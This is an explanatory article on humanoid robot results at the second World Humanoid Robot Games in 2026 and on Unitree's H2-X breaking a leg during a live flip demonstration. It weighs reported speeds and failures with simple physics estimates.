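The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held from 22 to 26 August 2026, drew 2,056 robots from 666 teams. That was about four times as many robots as in 2025, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026). Xinhua reported that robots competed in many events without remote control.

Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres for large robots in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) reports that the best of three Tiangong robots took 9.32 seconds in the preliminaries a few days earlier. Tiangong Ultra also won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, an average of 10.5 metres per second.

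This comparison is also closer than the one between the two half-marathon winners, because the maker and model name are the same. In April 2025, TechNode gave Tiangong Ultra's top speed as 12 kilometres per hour, or 3.3 metres per second. Sixteen months later, a robot with that name averaged 11.6 metres per second over 100 metres. The name covers more than one machine, though, as Xinhua distinguished a "Tiangong Ultra-2025" from a "Tiangong Ultra-2026" in its April 2026 captions.

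Yicai reported a higher speed, 12.66 metres per second, for Unitree's "Superman", but that was a maximum and isn't comparable with a race average, which includes the start. If Tiangong Ultra accelerated steadily for a second and a half and then held its speed, it reached about 12.7 metres per second. If it took longer to reach full speed, its top speed was higher still. Unitree's figure is plausible, but it doesn't show that Superman was faster than the robot that won the race, and a timed race against opponents is better evidence than a company's video.

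The falls continued. Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) describes robots that collapsed when the starting pistol fired, twitched while clearing obstacles, or hit the safety wall at the end of the track because they couldn't brake. A robot running at 11.6 metres per second needs nearly 17 metres to stop if it can slow by four metres per second each second. Sprint results depend on speed up to the finish line, so teams have little reason to train braking as carefully as acceleration unless the track leaves too little room to stop.

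Tang Jian, X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, gave current humanoids 60 out of 100 and said the other 40 points depended on stable control over long periods. Li Delong, a Unitree engineer, attributed the failures on the obstacle course mainly to balance, the order of movements and coordination of the body. Gao Naixiang, also a Unitree engineer, listed interrupted movements, errors in recognising targets and failed grasps in other events, and called them typical of robots in complex real-world settings. These failures are much closer to the problems robots face in useful work than a missed landing on a familiar stage is.

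Football tests some of the same abilities, because nobody can script where the ball will go. The main player in the large-robot tournament was Booster Robotics' T2, which can kick a ball at more than 100 kilometres per hour. Xinhua also reported that its system delay had fallen from ten milliseconds to four. A ball moving at 100 kilometres per hour travels 28 centimetres in ten milliseconds and 11 in four, so the shorter delay helps, but neither figure measures how well the robot chooses where to run or when to shoot.

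### The H2-X's broken leg

On 21 October 2026, Unitree unveiled the H2-X, a security and rescue robot nicknamed "Kung Fu Legend Guardian". Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (2026) describes a launch video in which the robot performed martial arts, shielded a person from an attack and lifted the front of a car. It also did a flip after jumping from a platform about four metres high. A body that drops four metres lands at nearly nine metres per second, compared with 6.3 from two metres.

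The next day, the H2-X gave a live kung fu demonstration at Unitree's partner conference in Hangzhou. It failed a side flip and lost part of a leg, as reported in Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Three days later, Unitree had not commented publicly or answered the newspaper's questions. Chinese social media users blamed the motion algorithms, the mechanical design or a lack of structural stiffness, but they had no published data on which to base these explanations.

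This time, a new Unitree robot failed at the company's own event, with no customer or rival involved. It failed at a kind of move that a G1 had landed on video nineteen months earlier. The H2-X was a new and apparently much larger machine, so the accident doesn't show that the G1s at the gala were unreliable. Failed flips also do more damage to larger robots.

One failure is also weak evidence about how often the H2-X falls. If it landed this flip 95 times out of 100, one audience in twenty would still see it fail. The broken leg is more worrying than the missed landing, because a robot meant for rescue work has to survive some falls. The launch video showed only successful landings, so viewers couldn't tell from it how well the robot would survive a fall.

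At the same conference, Wang Xingxing said a breakthrough in physical AI would most likely come within one to three years, down from the two to ten he had estimated in the summer. Unitree's shares rose 20 percent the next day.
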